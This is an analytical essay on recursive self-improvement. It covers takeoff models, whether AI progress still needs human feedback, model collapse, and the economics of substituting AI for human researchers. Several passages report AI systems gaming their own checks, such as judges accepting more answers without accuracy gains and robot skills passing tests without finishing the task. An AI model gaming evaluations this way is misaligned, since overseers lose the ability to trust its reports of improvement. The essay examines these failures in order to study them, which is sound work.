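# Testing forecasts of recursive self-improvement: what follows if AI still needs human feedback

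## Recursive self-improvement and the models that forecast it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which in turn help make still better ones. The term doesn't specify how much people contribute or whether progress speeds up. Some forecasters expect that people will soon drop out of the process and that progress will then accelerate sharply, while others predict only one of these. If the process turned out to depend on human feedback, meaning any judgement, correction, choice of direction or new data that people supply, that would refute some of these forecasts but barely affect others.

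### Good's argument and its later name

The idea is much older than the name. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would never need to invent anything again. The economist Tom Cunningham puts this passage first in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of nearly thirty publications on the subject.

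Good had made much the same argument six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), and added that people would no longer have to work. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, identifies Turing as a looser forerunner because he thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip us once they had begun to think. Good combined two ideas that later writers have had to separate: that machines would do the designing by themselves, and that the results would improve explosively.

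The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it, and plausibly with coining it. He wrote about it in 2001 and again in 2008, and had in mind a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, read him as emphasizing that the program should improve its capacity to improve, as well as its performance at tasks. A chess program that plays against itself gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs, so its improvement is not recursive in Yudkowsky's sense.

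According to a later summary of his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also predicted that a process capable of real progress on other processes would, when applied to itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for runaway improvement. He considered progress at a human-like pace extremely unlikely.

### Three claims under one name

The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts how the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suddenly spread on social media in June 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on how much AI had raised the productivity of the company's engineers. By then people were using the phrase to mean quite different things. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill sorted out these meanings in a note for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do.

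They found that everyone uses the term to mean some feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models. Cunningham and Whitfill put the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the discussion forum LessWrong among those for whom any such feedback is enough. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity qualifies if it need only contribute to its own improvement.

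Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the Anthropic report, defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. They added that nobody had reached that point and that it was not inevitable. In his newsletter that same month, which Cunningham quotes, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

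Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. AI systems might run all of AI research unaided, yet progress could slow because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good, arguing that his intelligence explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find. Progress might also speed up at a laboratory that keeps the same staff for years, with people choosing every research direction, if better AI makes that staff productive enough.

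Whether Anthropic has begun recursive self-improvement depends on which meaning of the term is used. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising nearly twice as fast as a year before and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. People remained in control of the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic is therefore already engaged in recursive self-improvement as Karpathy uses the term, but not as Favaro and Clark use it, and Lambert's usage leaves the question open. Cunningham and colleagues, in a rough calculation two months earlier, judged the feedback still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Outsiders can do little to check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted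 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes two forms of recursive self-improvement by what the AI changes. In the "easy" form, AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, while in the "hard" form, a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. The easy form is close to what Favaro and Clark describe.

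A system can also modify itself without any recursion. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities announced that a model had rewritten some of its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), every session began from the original weights, so the gains never built on one another. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems, and no other group has yet replicated it. In a survey of the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Wen found no study that establishes reliably accelerating improvement.

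In what follows "recursive self-improvement" has the wide meaning of the opening sentence, and autonomy and acceleration are separate questions about it.

### What a takeoff model takes in and gives out

A takeoff model is a model, usually mathematical, of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to AI research. Its inputs include the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and data, and numbers for how strongly each affects progress. Its output is a path of capability over time. Some modellers use this path to predict dates for milestones, such as the "superhuman coder" in the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*. Others derive only the condition under which growth would speed up.

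Modellers also differ in what they expect to grow. Tom Davidson wrote in 2021 about world output and called growth above 30 per cent a year "explosive". Output and AI capability can grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness to the rest of the economy lags.

Their baseline model is simple enough to work through by hand. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) needed to reach a given capability. If researchers can train an equally good model with half the calculation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. One measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

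More efficient algorithms, combined with training compute, produce more capable AI, which then helps researchers make the algorithms even more efficient.

An elasticity measures the strength of each link in the loop. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs unchanged. If a laboratory with 1 per cent more researchers finds improvements 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. When one link leads into another, their combined elasticity is the product of the two.

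Algorithmic efficiency affects further improvement by two routes. One is direct, since past discoveries may make the next discovery easier, or harder once researchers have used up the easy ideas. Let *d* be the elasticity for this route. The other route runs through AI capability, with *c* for the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability and *r* for the effect of capability on the pace of research. Growth speeds up when

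*d* + *r* × *c* > 1

The threshold is 1 because a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency must also raise the amount of improvement per year by 1 per cent to keep the percentage growth rate constant, which makes growth exponential. If the yearly improvement rises by more than that, the percentage rate climbs. If it rises by less, the rate gradually falls towards zero. With invented values of 0.4 for *d* and 0.5 for *c*, raising *r* from 1 to 1.4 raises the sum from 0.9 to 1.1, so growth accelerates instead of slowing. A moderate disagreement about how much capable AI speeds up research can therefore change a forecast from slowing growth to accelerating growth.

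Human labour and training compute stay constant throughout this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call the result above the threshold self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in AI capabilities that speeds up although outside inputs do not increase. (Strictly, the formula concerns algorithmic efficiency, and capability follows only if *c* does not shrink too quickly.) The definition allows for substantial human labour, as long as the acceleration does not come from adding more of it.

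If the sum always stayed above 1 by a fixed margin, algorithmic efficiency in the equation would reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Few people take the infinity literally. David Roodman, who fitted a related equation to the history of world output in 2020, expected that a real explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". Elasticities can also fall as some input becomes scarce, in which case the acceleration is temporary.

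Testing these forecasts against real progress requires a measure of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues name two common ones, though they warn that both have flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

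### When an observation counts against a forecast

An observation refutes a forecast if the forecast ruled it out. For example, a forecast that no AI company will employ human researchers in 2030 is wrong if even one still does. Predicting only that progress will speed up rules out much less. That forecast isn't refuted if progress still needs people, unless the predicted speed-up depended on replacing them.

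Forecasts are rarely refuted outright, because most careful forecasters give probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it does not happen, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong. An observation can still shift the balance between two hypotheses. The likelihood ratio measures the size of that shift by dividing the probability of the observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other.

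Suppose you notice that your neighbours' car is not in the drive, and you wonder whether they have gone on holiday. The chance of an empty drive is perhaps 90 per cent if they are away and about 30 per cent if they are not, since they also drive to work and to the shops. The likelihood ratio is 90 to 30, or 3, in favour of a holiday. If you thought the odds of a holiday were 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 per cent) before you noticed the car was gone, you multiply by 3 and get 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

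Suppose you look across at three in the morning and all the family's windows are dark. They would be dark whether the family was in Spain or asleep upstairs, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and you would learn almost nothing by looking at that hour every night for a week.

### How things stand in late 2026

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, note that several leading laboratories report AI as the source of most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The share of code written by AI is weak evidence on whether improvement needs people, since one would expect it either way. The source of the research ideas is better evidence, and it has begun to shift a little. On 18 November OpenAI published a report on its own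 research, which is summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026). Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had credited people with every central idea behind the September model, GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Their colleagues in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still traced every idea they named to a person.

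## What it means for self-improvement to require human feedback

The claim that improvement requires human feedback is about what would happen without that feedback, so a definition has to refer to that case. The researchers at OpenAI could trace the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra to people, but that doesn't show what would have happened without those people. The company's models might have come up with the same ideas a month later, with others that worked as well, or with nothing.

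Improvement is autonomous if it continues over successive generations without slowing when people provide no new feedback. It is human-coupled if it slows or stops without that feedback, however much of the work AI does. For example, if AI writes all of a laboratory's code and runs every experiment, but progress would halve without the six people who choose the experiments, improvement there is still human-coupled. If another laboratory employs hundreds of researchers but its models would improve just as fast without them, improvement there is autonomous.

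The word "new" excludes what people have already contributed. Language models learn from text that people wrote and run on chips that people designed. If that counted as a continuing need, no system could ever be autonomous, and the question could be settled without observing anything. The definitions therefore assume that past contributions remain in place and concern only what happens if people add nothing more.

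### Versions of the requirement

People contribute research ideas and choose a direction, judge whether a change is an improvement, produce new training data, and give permission to proceed. A system can depend on them for one of these but not the others. For example, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites a program to make it faster can generate every attempt itself and rank them by running time, but a person decided that the program was worth speeding up. A system that learns to write comedy has a goal everyone knows, but it needs an audience to show which jokes work.

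Permission, unlike the other contributions, carries no information about how to build a better model. A committee that approves every request only delays the work. If its members start to refuse requests and explain why, they also supply judgement.

It also matters why human feedback is needed. People might be necessary in principle, because no AI system could do their part. One working counterexample would refute that claim. They might be necessary at present, because today's systems do their part badly. That need could disappear within months, and only experiments can measure it. Or a laboratory might keep people involved by choice or because the law requires it, even though its AI systems could manage alone. Such a rule lasts until someone repeals or breaks it, and it isn't evidence about what AI systems can do.

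The amount of human feedback needed per generation may stay fixed or grow with AI output. A generation is one full cycle, from an improvement in AI to its effect on the next improvement. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 changes in one generation and 10,000 in the next, and people check 20 of the first 1,000. If each generation needs a fixed amount of checking, people check 20 again, and their share falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the need grows in proportion to output, they have to check 200. If their share falls only to 1 per cent, they have to check 100, so their work grows fivefold even though their share halves. Even a fixed amount per generation can be a heavy burden when generations are short. Twenty days of checking per generation comes to 20 days a year if a generation lasts a year, and 240 if it lasts a month.

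### Doing without people and doing without a check

A system that needs hardly any human labour may still depend on something outside itself to correct it. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) imagine an automated scientist that reads instruments, runs experiments and sends its conjectures to a proof checker with little human intervention. They call such a system operationally autonomous. Measurements and failed proofs could still show that it was wrong.

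An epistemically closed loop, in their terms, has no such check, because the same family of models produces the training targets, the evidence and the evaluations. They contrast it with an externally evaluated loop, in which a model may generate nearly all the data but a rule, a measurement or a program determines what counts as success. A more ambitious loop would also build explicit hypotheses and devise tests to choose between them. On this account, a closed loop is a problem because nothing in it could contradict the system, not because people have left it.

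A short calculation shows why a closed loop has no reason to improve. Let *Q* stand for the probabilities that the current model assigns to its possible outputs, and *R* for those of its successor. If the successor learns to imitate samples from *Q*, its expected loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

*H*(*Q*) is the entropy, or spread, of the current model's outputs, and the successor cannot change it. *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far the successor differs from the current model. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

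Even copying is imperfect when samples are finite. If a rare output is missing from the sample, a successor that reproduces the sample exactly will never produce it again. Diversity can be measured as the probability that two outputs picked at random are different. When each generation copies a sample of *N* outputs from the one before, diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/*N* per generation. With samples of 100, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

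Researchers call this degeneration model collapse when it occurs in models trained on the output of earlier models. Several studies found collapse when each generation's synthetic data replaced the previous data. Others avoided it by adding the synthetic data to the old data or by correcting the synthetic data before using it. Zenil and colleagues regard these results as compatible because the studies used different training procedures.

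A simple case also shows how much outside information would be enough. If each generation takes a share *a* of its probabilities from a fixed outside source and the rest from the current model, the gap between the model and the source is multiplied by 1 − *a* each time. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining gap is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which leaves 1 per cent after 99 generations. The gap continues to shrink towards zero even though the outside share does too. But with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the outside share shrinks too quickly, and the gap never falls below half its original size. The gap shrinks to zero if the sum of the shares over all generations grows without limit.

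Zenil earlier argued that a loop must degenerate if the outside share vanishes, but Zenil and colleagues now say that claim was too strong. Their formula is far simpler than the training of a real neural network, but it shows that a tiny and shrinking contribution can be enough to prevent degeneration. The formula also doesn't specify the outside source, which could be a thermometer instead of a person.

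One test of the idea used a toy problem in which a learner had to work out a hidden rule. A learner that trained only on its own output finished with 54 per cent accuracy on outside tests and identified the rule in 2 per cent of cases. A learner given independently verified observations reached 99 and 88 per cent, and one that chose which observations to ask for reached 100 per cent on both measures. All three agreed perfectly throughout with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency could not show which one was improving.

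### When the evaluator has to improve as well

A fixed test is enough when the task stays the same. Checkmate wins a chess game however strong the program is. But Good's intelligence explosion would have to extend across many fields, including machine design, and a test that separates poor research proposals from decent ones may be useless for separating good ones from brilliant ones. The standard therefore has to rise as the system improves. If people raise it, self-improvement still requires human feedback. If the AI system raises it, the standard and the performance change together, so a rising score could mean either that the system has improved or that its tests have become easier to pass.

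On a small scale, AI systems have already passed checks meant to confirm improvement without getting better at their tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but their accuracy, checked against hidden solutions, did not change. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests although the robot never completed the task.

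An evaluation is not independent if the system used the test tasks to choose among its changes, or if the grader shares the errors of the judge that guided those choices. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60 per cent reported results on tasks that were not used to select changes. Of the 26 studies that claimed the improvement procedure itself had got better, only four compared an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point and on the same budget.

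Using a different AI model as the examiner may not solve the problem. When Zenil and colleagues compared 26 language models on predicting simple sequences of digits, the models' deviations from the ideal predictors were correlated, more strongly within model families (0.47) than between them (0.29). Because they chose that test after seeing another result, it is only a hint that AI examiners might share some blind spots with the models they examine.

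One remedy is to change the evaluator gradually. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends independent tests and overlapping versions of the evaluator, so that old and new can grade the same work. Iacob, Jovanović and Lane (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, went further and let evaluators improve alongside the systems they grade. For mathematical proofs, their grader wrote its own marking scheme and did better than fixed graders with a third as much search. But they had anchored it to marks that people had given to solutions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those marks already existed, so the grader may have needed no new human feedback, but the result does not show how far it could have improved before needing more.

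### Are people the last layer of verification?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), by Mingguang Chen, Licheng Wang and Bo Qu, is the broadest survey of this research. It sorts 1,250 papers by what a system improves and who validates the improvement. A system may improve its behaviour while in use (393 papers), its own weights through training (340), the evaluator that defines "better" (318) or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. In some systems a person validates every change, while in others an automatic signal, such as a test suite, selects the changes and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a third group, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

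Nearly all the papers describe automatic selection with people auditing the outcome. Chen, Wang and Qu also rank the signals that stand in for human judgement, putting proof checkers first, then tests that run the code, learned judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. They noticed that systems with better signals have improved more, but did not measure this. Since no signal can yet replace human research judgement, they conclude that people are the field's "verification layer of last resort".

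The count of papers is weak evidence for this. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, using titles and abstracts, and a single annotator made corrections. More importantly, a paper can be classed as audited because people were present, even if they changed nothing. Finding out whether they were needed would require repeating the work without them.

One group in the survey came close to removing human feedback. Its system, A-Evolve-Training, ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks and four rounds without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came 8th out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal development score rose to record highs while the external score didn't move, and the system began to count such rises against a candidate. One might have expected people to make this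 sort of correction. However, people had chosen the objective and the range of options to search, and the system could check itself against the external score.

The survey's conclusion is better supported for tasks whose answers no program can check. Twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals too optimistically to serve as a first filter. When AI agents wrote whole research papers, automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. Reviews that also examined the code and data, and a further review by people, showed that this rating was too generous.

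Chen, Wang and Qu point out that judging a proposal is a different task from thinking of one. A system could grade every proposal correctly and still spend years on a question that was no longer worth asking. Machines might therefore take over all verification while people were still needed to decide what to work on, a possibility that is missed when people are described as the last layer of verification. That description is plausible for judgements that nothing else can yet check, but it does not hold for every improvement loop.

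### Four hard cases

A program that learns Go by playing against itself under fixed rules is autonomous by the definition above, even though people invented Go, because its games supply the data and the rules decide the winner. Like a chess program that plays against itself, it isn't recursive in Yudkowsky's sense. Researchers have extended self-play to reasoning. In a system called R-Zero, which uses no problems from people, one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of what another copy can solve. Similar systems work well where a program can check the answers. But their progress can slow, because the copy that sets the problems tends to settle on a narrow range that earns it rewards, which leaves the other copy less and less to learn from.

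A reward model is harder to classify. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. If they train it once and reuse it for ten generations of AI, nobody supplies new feedback, yet every generation depends on the old choices. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a related arrangement, in which a model generates data, a verifier throws out the bad examples, and the model retrains on the rest. They began with a small image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits were sharp and looked much like those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, whereas without the verifier they degenerated badly.

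In the long run, however, they predict mathematically that such a model will settle on the verifier's own best estimate, including its errors. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets there but not the result. Unless the verifier is perfect, the early gains level off and may reverse. They proved this for linear regression and found the same pattern in small neural networks, so it may not hold exactly for large models. Their verifier also only accepts or rejects outputs, whereas a reward model scores them. Chen, Wang and Qu report a similar pattern in their survey of other work, in which a system's true quality peaks and then falls when developers optimise it hard enough for a learned reward.

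A laboratory with a frozen reward model could look autonomous for three generations and turn out to be human-coupled in the fourth, if improvement slowed and only new human choices could restore its pace. The test therefore has to specify how long the laboratory runs without new human feedback.

Much the same is true of tests that people wrote once and that a laboratory has run for years. They need no further human labour, and they are more dependable than a learned judge because they run the actual code. But a program can pass them without being correct, and each time a laboratory uses them to choose between versions, a version may win by luck. Good statistical practice can make such lucky wins less common. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report an experiment in which existing methods wrongly promoted up to 20.7 per cent of changes and a stricter method wrongly promoted none. No statistical method helps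 once every version gets full marks. Someone then has to write harder tests, and the question is whether AI can do it.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an AI agent to build a benchmark of ten tasks and revise it ten times, using solvers' scores and criticism from AI judges. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the revisions, then took the finished tests. It scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent had built without human direction, so those tests were far too easy. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies answer their reviewers' objections, Claude scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent one sentence of direction, and 65.9 when the agent had received a detailed specification and a list of sources to use.

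The comparison is imperfect because there was only one unaided run, in which the agent chose its own subject, and because a person had picked the sources that came with the detailed instructions. In a cleaner trial on a different subject, the team stopped one run after five rounds and continued it in two versions that differed only in whether they received further human guidance. The guided version produced harder tests. This is evidence that people are currently needed to write such tests, though Li and colleagues expect this to change as models get stronger.

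The last case is an AI laboratory where people's only official job is to approve the final model. Whether it is human-coupled depends on what happens while a model awaits approval. If the model can already start building its successor inside the company, a missing approval delays sales but not improvement. If work on the successor has to wait, the loop stops, but only because of the company's rule. The approvers may also do more than their title suggests. If they send a model back with reasons that help make the next version better, they supply judgement that the laboratory might lack without them.

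### The case for keeping people involved

Some researchers would keep people involved in AI self-improvement even if it could run without them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want laboratories to build AI that does research with people, which they call co-improvement. They expect this to be faster than trying to remove people, because human researchers and AI systems currently have different strengths. Past breakthroughs, such as the large labelled photograph collection ImageNet and the neural network AlexNet trained on it, took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends. Weston and Foerster think a partnership would find the next ones sooner.

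Weston and Foerster also expect AI that improves through collaboration with people to be safer than AI that improves alone, which might pursue a badly specified goal. People who take part at every step can steer the research. Laboratories made AI good at coding by targeting that skill, and Weston and Foerster propose to do the same for collaboration. They suggest benchmarks and training for choosing problems together, designing experiments and working out what went wrong.

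The argument about speed is a claim about the present, and Weston and Foerster offered no measurements for it. Li and colleagues, including Weston, provide some for one kind of task in their benchmark experiment. Weston and Foerster say that AI is not *yet* mature enough to improve itself fully, but they do not claim that people are necessary in principle. They expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can fully improve itself.

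The safety argument for involving people in the research would hold even if they slowed it down, so it is not evidence about whether improvement would continue without them. If a laboratory followed this argument and had people work on every project, nobody could tell from its results how fast the research would have gone without them.

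## How a need for people changes what a takeoff model predicts

Unlike a laboratory, a takeoff model can easily be rerun without people. People can affect the forecast through the strength of the self-improvement loop (how much each improvement adds to the next) or its tempo (how long each cycle takes). These effects need separate treatment because waiting for people can slow the loop without weakening it.

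### The strength of the loop

In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, growth speeds up when *d* + *r* × *c* is greater than 1, where *d* stands for the direct route from past progress to further progress and *r* × *c* for the route through AI capability. To get closer to something measurable, they combine human researchers, AI systems and the computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. They assume that more capable AI speeds up research only by adding to this effort. The link *r* is then the product of two others: *q*, the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and *e*, the elasticity of the pace of improvement to research effort. Replacing *r* with *e* × *q*, subtracting *d* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

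*e*/(1 − *d*) × *q* × *c* > 1

(The division assumes that *d* is below 1. If it were above 1, progress would accelerate with a fixed number of researchers and no help from AI.)

The first factor, *e*/(1 − *d*), is the return to research, which measures how much progress extra effort produces after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Past growth rates are enough to estimate it. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate *g*, the amount of improvement per year must also grow at the rate *g*. Research effort growing at a rate *h* contributes *e* × *h* to that, and past progress contributes *d* × *g*. So *g* = *e* × *h* + *d* × *g*, and the return to research is *g*/*h*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows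 tenfold a year, which would make the return about 2.1 with the same growth in effort.

The factor *c*, which links algorithmic efficiency to capability, is about 6.5 if capability is the exponential of the ECI score. This means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI score. The estimate of *c* comes from the relation between ECI scores and training compute, so it assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. That may be wrong, since there is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones.

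The remaining factor, *q*, is the hardest to measure. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, *q* has to exceed about 0.15, meaning that one more ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. A need for people affects *q* because it limits how much research effort can grow when only the AI improves.

### Complements and substitutes

Suppose every research project needs one day of a person's judgement and one day of AI work, and neither can do the other's part. Ten researchers can then finish at most ten projects a day, however capable the AI becomes. Economists call inputs that work only in fixed proportions strict complements. Once the ten researchers are fully occupied, better AI adds nothing to research effort, so *q* falls to zero, and so does the whole product. Algorithmic efficiency still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year unless the laboratory hires more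 researchers. With a return to research of 1, it would have to triple its number of researchers every year to triple algorithmic efficiency every year.

A less rigid case is a series of projects in which each builds on the last, so they cannot run in parallel. Each takes a person one day and then an AI system one day. If AI becomes ten times as fast, a project takes 1.1 days instead of 2, and the laboratory completes 1.8 times as many. A hundredfold speed-up raises that to 1.98 times as many, and no speed-up can more than double the number. At the start, making AI 1 per cent faster raises the number of projects by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold speed-up, another 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent. Such a loop might accelerate for a while and then stall, even though AI was still improving.

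If AI can also do the person's part, but needs five times as much computing power for it as for its own part, the ceiling disappears. As AI labour becomes cheaper, the laboratory can pay for the extra computing power, and losing its staff matters less and less.

The elasticity of substitution is the usual measure of how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one puts a ceiling on output. It is 0.5 in the series of projects and zero for strict complements. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling. There is also no ceiling at exactly 1, but each input then keeps a constant share of spending. Increasing an input by 1 per cent raises output by that share of 1 per cent.

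### When the human part keeps shrinking

A ceiling set by the need for people can rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so a fixed workforce limits research effort at any given level of automation. But when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks, which raises the ceiling.

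If people must do a share *p* of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution is *s*, the ceiling on research is (1/*p*) to the power 1/(1 − *s*), as a multiple of what the same people could achieve without AI. With strict complements (*s* = 0), the ceiling is 2 times if people must do half the tasks and 10 times if they must do a tenth. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceilings rise to about 6 and 370 times, because plentiful AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for scarce human work. So a forecast can depend more on how much a shortage of people limits research than on whether people are necessary.

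In this model the human share never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate without more staff or chips. This happens only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the ceiling and the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply. At 0.61, more than doubling the ceiling requires the share of human-only tasks to fall by at least 24 per cent. More AI labour is needed because automating more tasks is no use if the AI workers are spread too thinly.

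Tadepalli's central estimates satisfy both conditions. Each doubling of effort produces 3.45 doublings of the ceiling and 1.07 doublings of AI labour, though both uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. Acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of simulation runs. The supply of AI labour was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of runs, so on these numbers it is a more likely obstacle than the tasks that only people can do.

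I would be wary of leaning on that last result.

 

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. This in effect treats a task as automatable once it is short enough, so a five-minute judgement that only a person could make would count as automated. The model also assumes that the human share keeps shrinking at the same rate for ever. If 5 per cent of tasks stayed human permanently, the formula would put the ceiling at about 2,200 times the output of people working alone, or at only 20 times if the tasks were strict complements. Output could accelerate for a while under either ceiling, but for very different lengths of time.

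Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They call the evidence for this indirect and point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would constrain progress.

### The evidence on substitution

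No study has measured how well AI labour replaces human labour across AI research as a whole. The nearest estimates are of how well thinking can replace computing power. They come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024 computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the paper examines how much more of it these companies used per employee in response.

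Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. A laboratory short of chips could compensate by designing better experiments. For the second estimate, they assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models keep growing, so the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. This estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements. On that estimate, a million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

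We can't tell from the data which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The two figures may define training differently, but the gap is very large. The constant ratio also fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's second estimate depends on. When they calculated the price of computing in another way, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

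Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can completely replace human researchers, and then ask whether chips would hold it back. Even with perfect data, their result would therefore apply only to what happens after people become unnecessary, not to whether they will.

### How much of the budget AI would need

Spending offers another way to estimate *q*. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will shift its budget until an extra dollar achieves the same everywhere. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to inference compute, the computing power that runs AI models once they are trained. They treat AI labour as the quantity of inference compute multiplied by capability to the power *k*, which gives

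*q* = *k* × AI inference's share of research spending

The exponent *k* measures how much a model's quality is worth in terms of the number of copies running. Older studies imply a value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a model that scores one ECI point higher is worth as much as running 35 per cent more copies of the old one. At 0.15, it is worth as much as running 16 per cent more copies.

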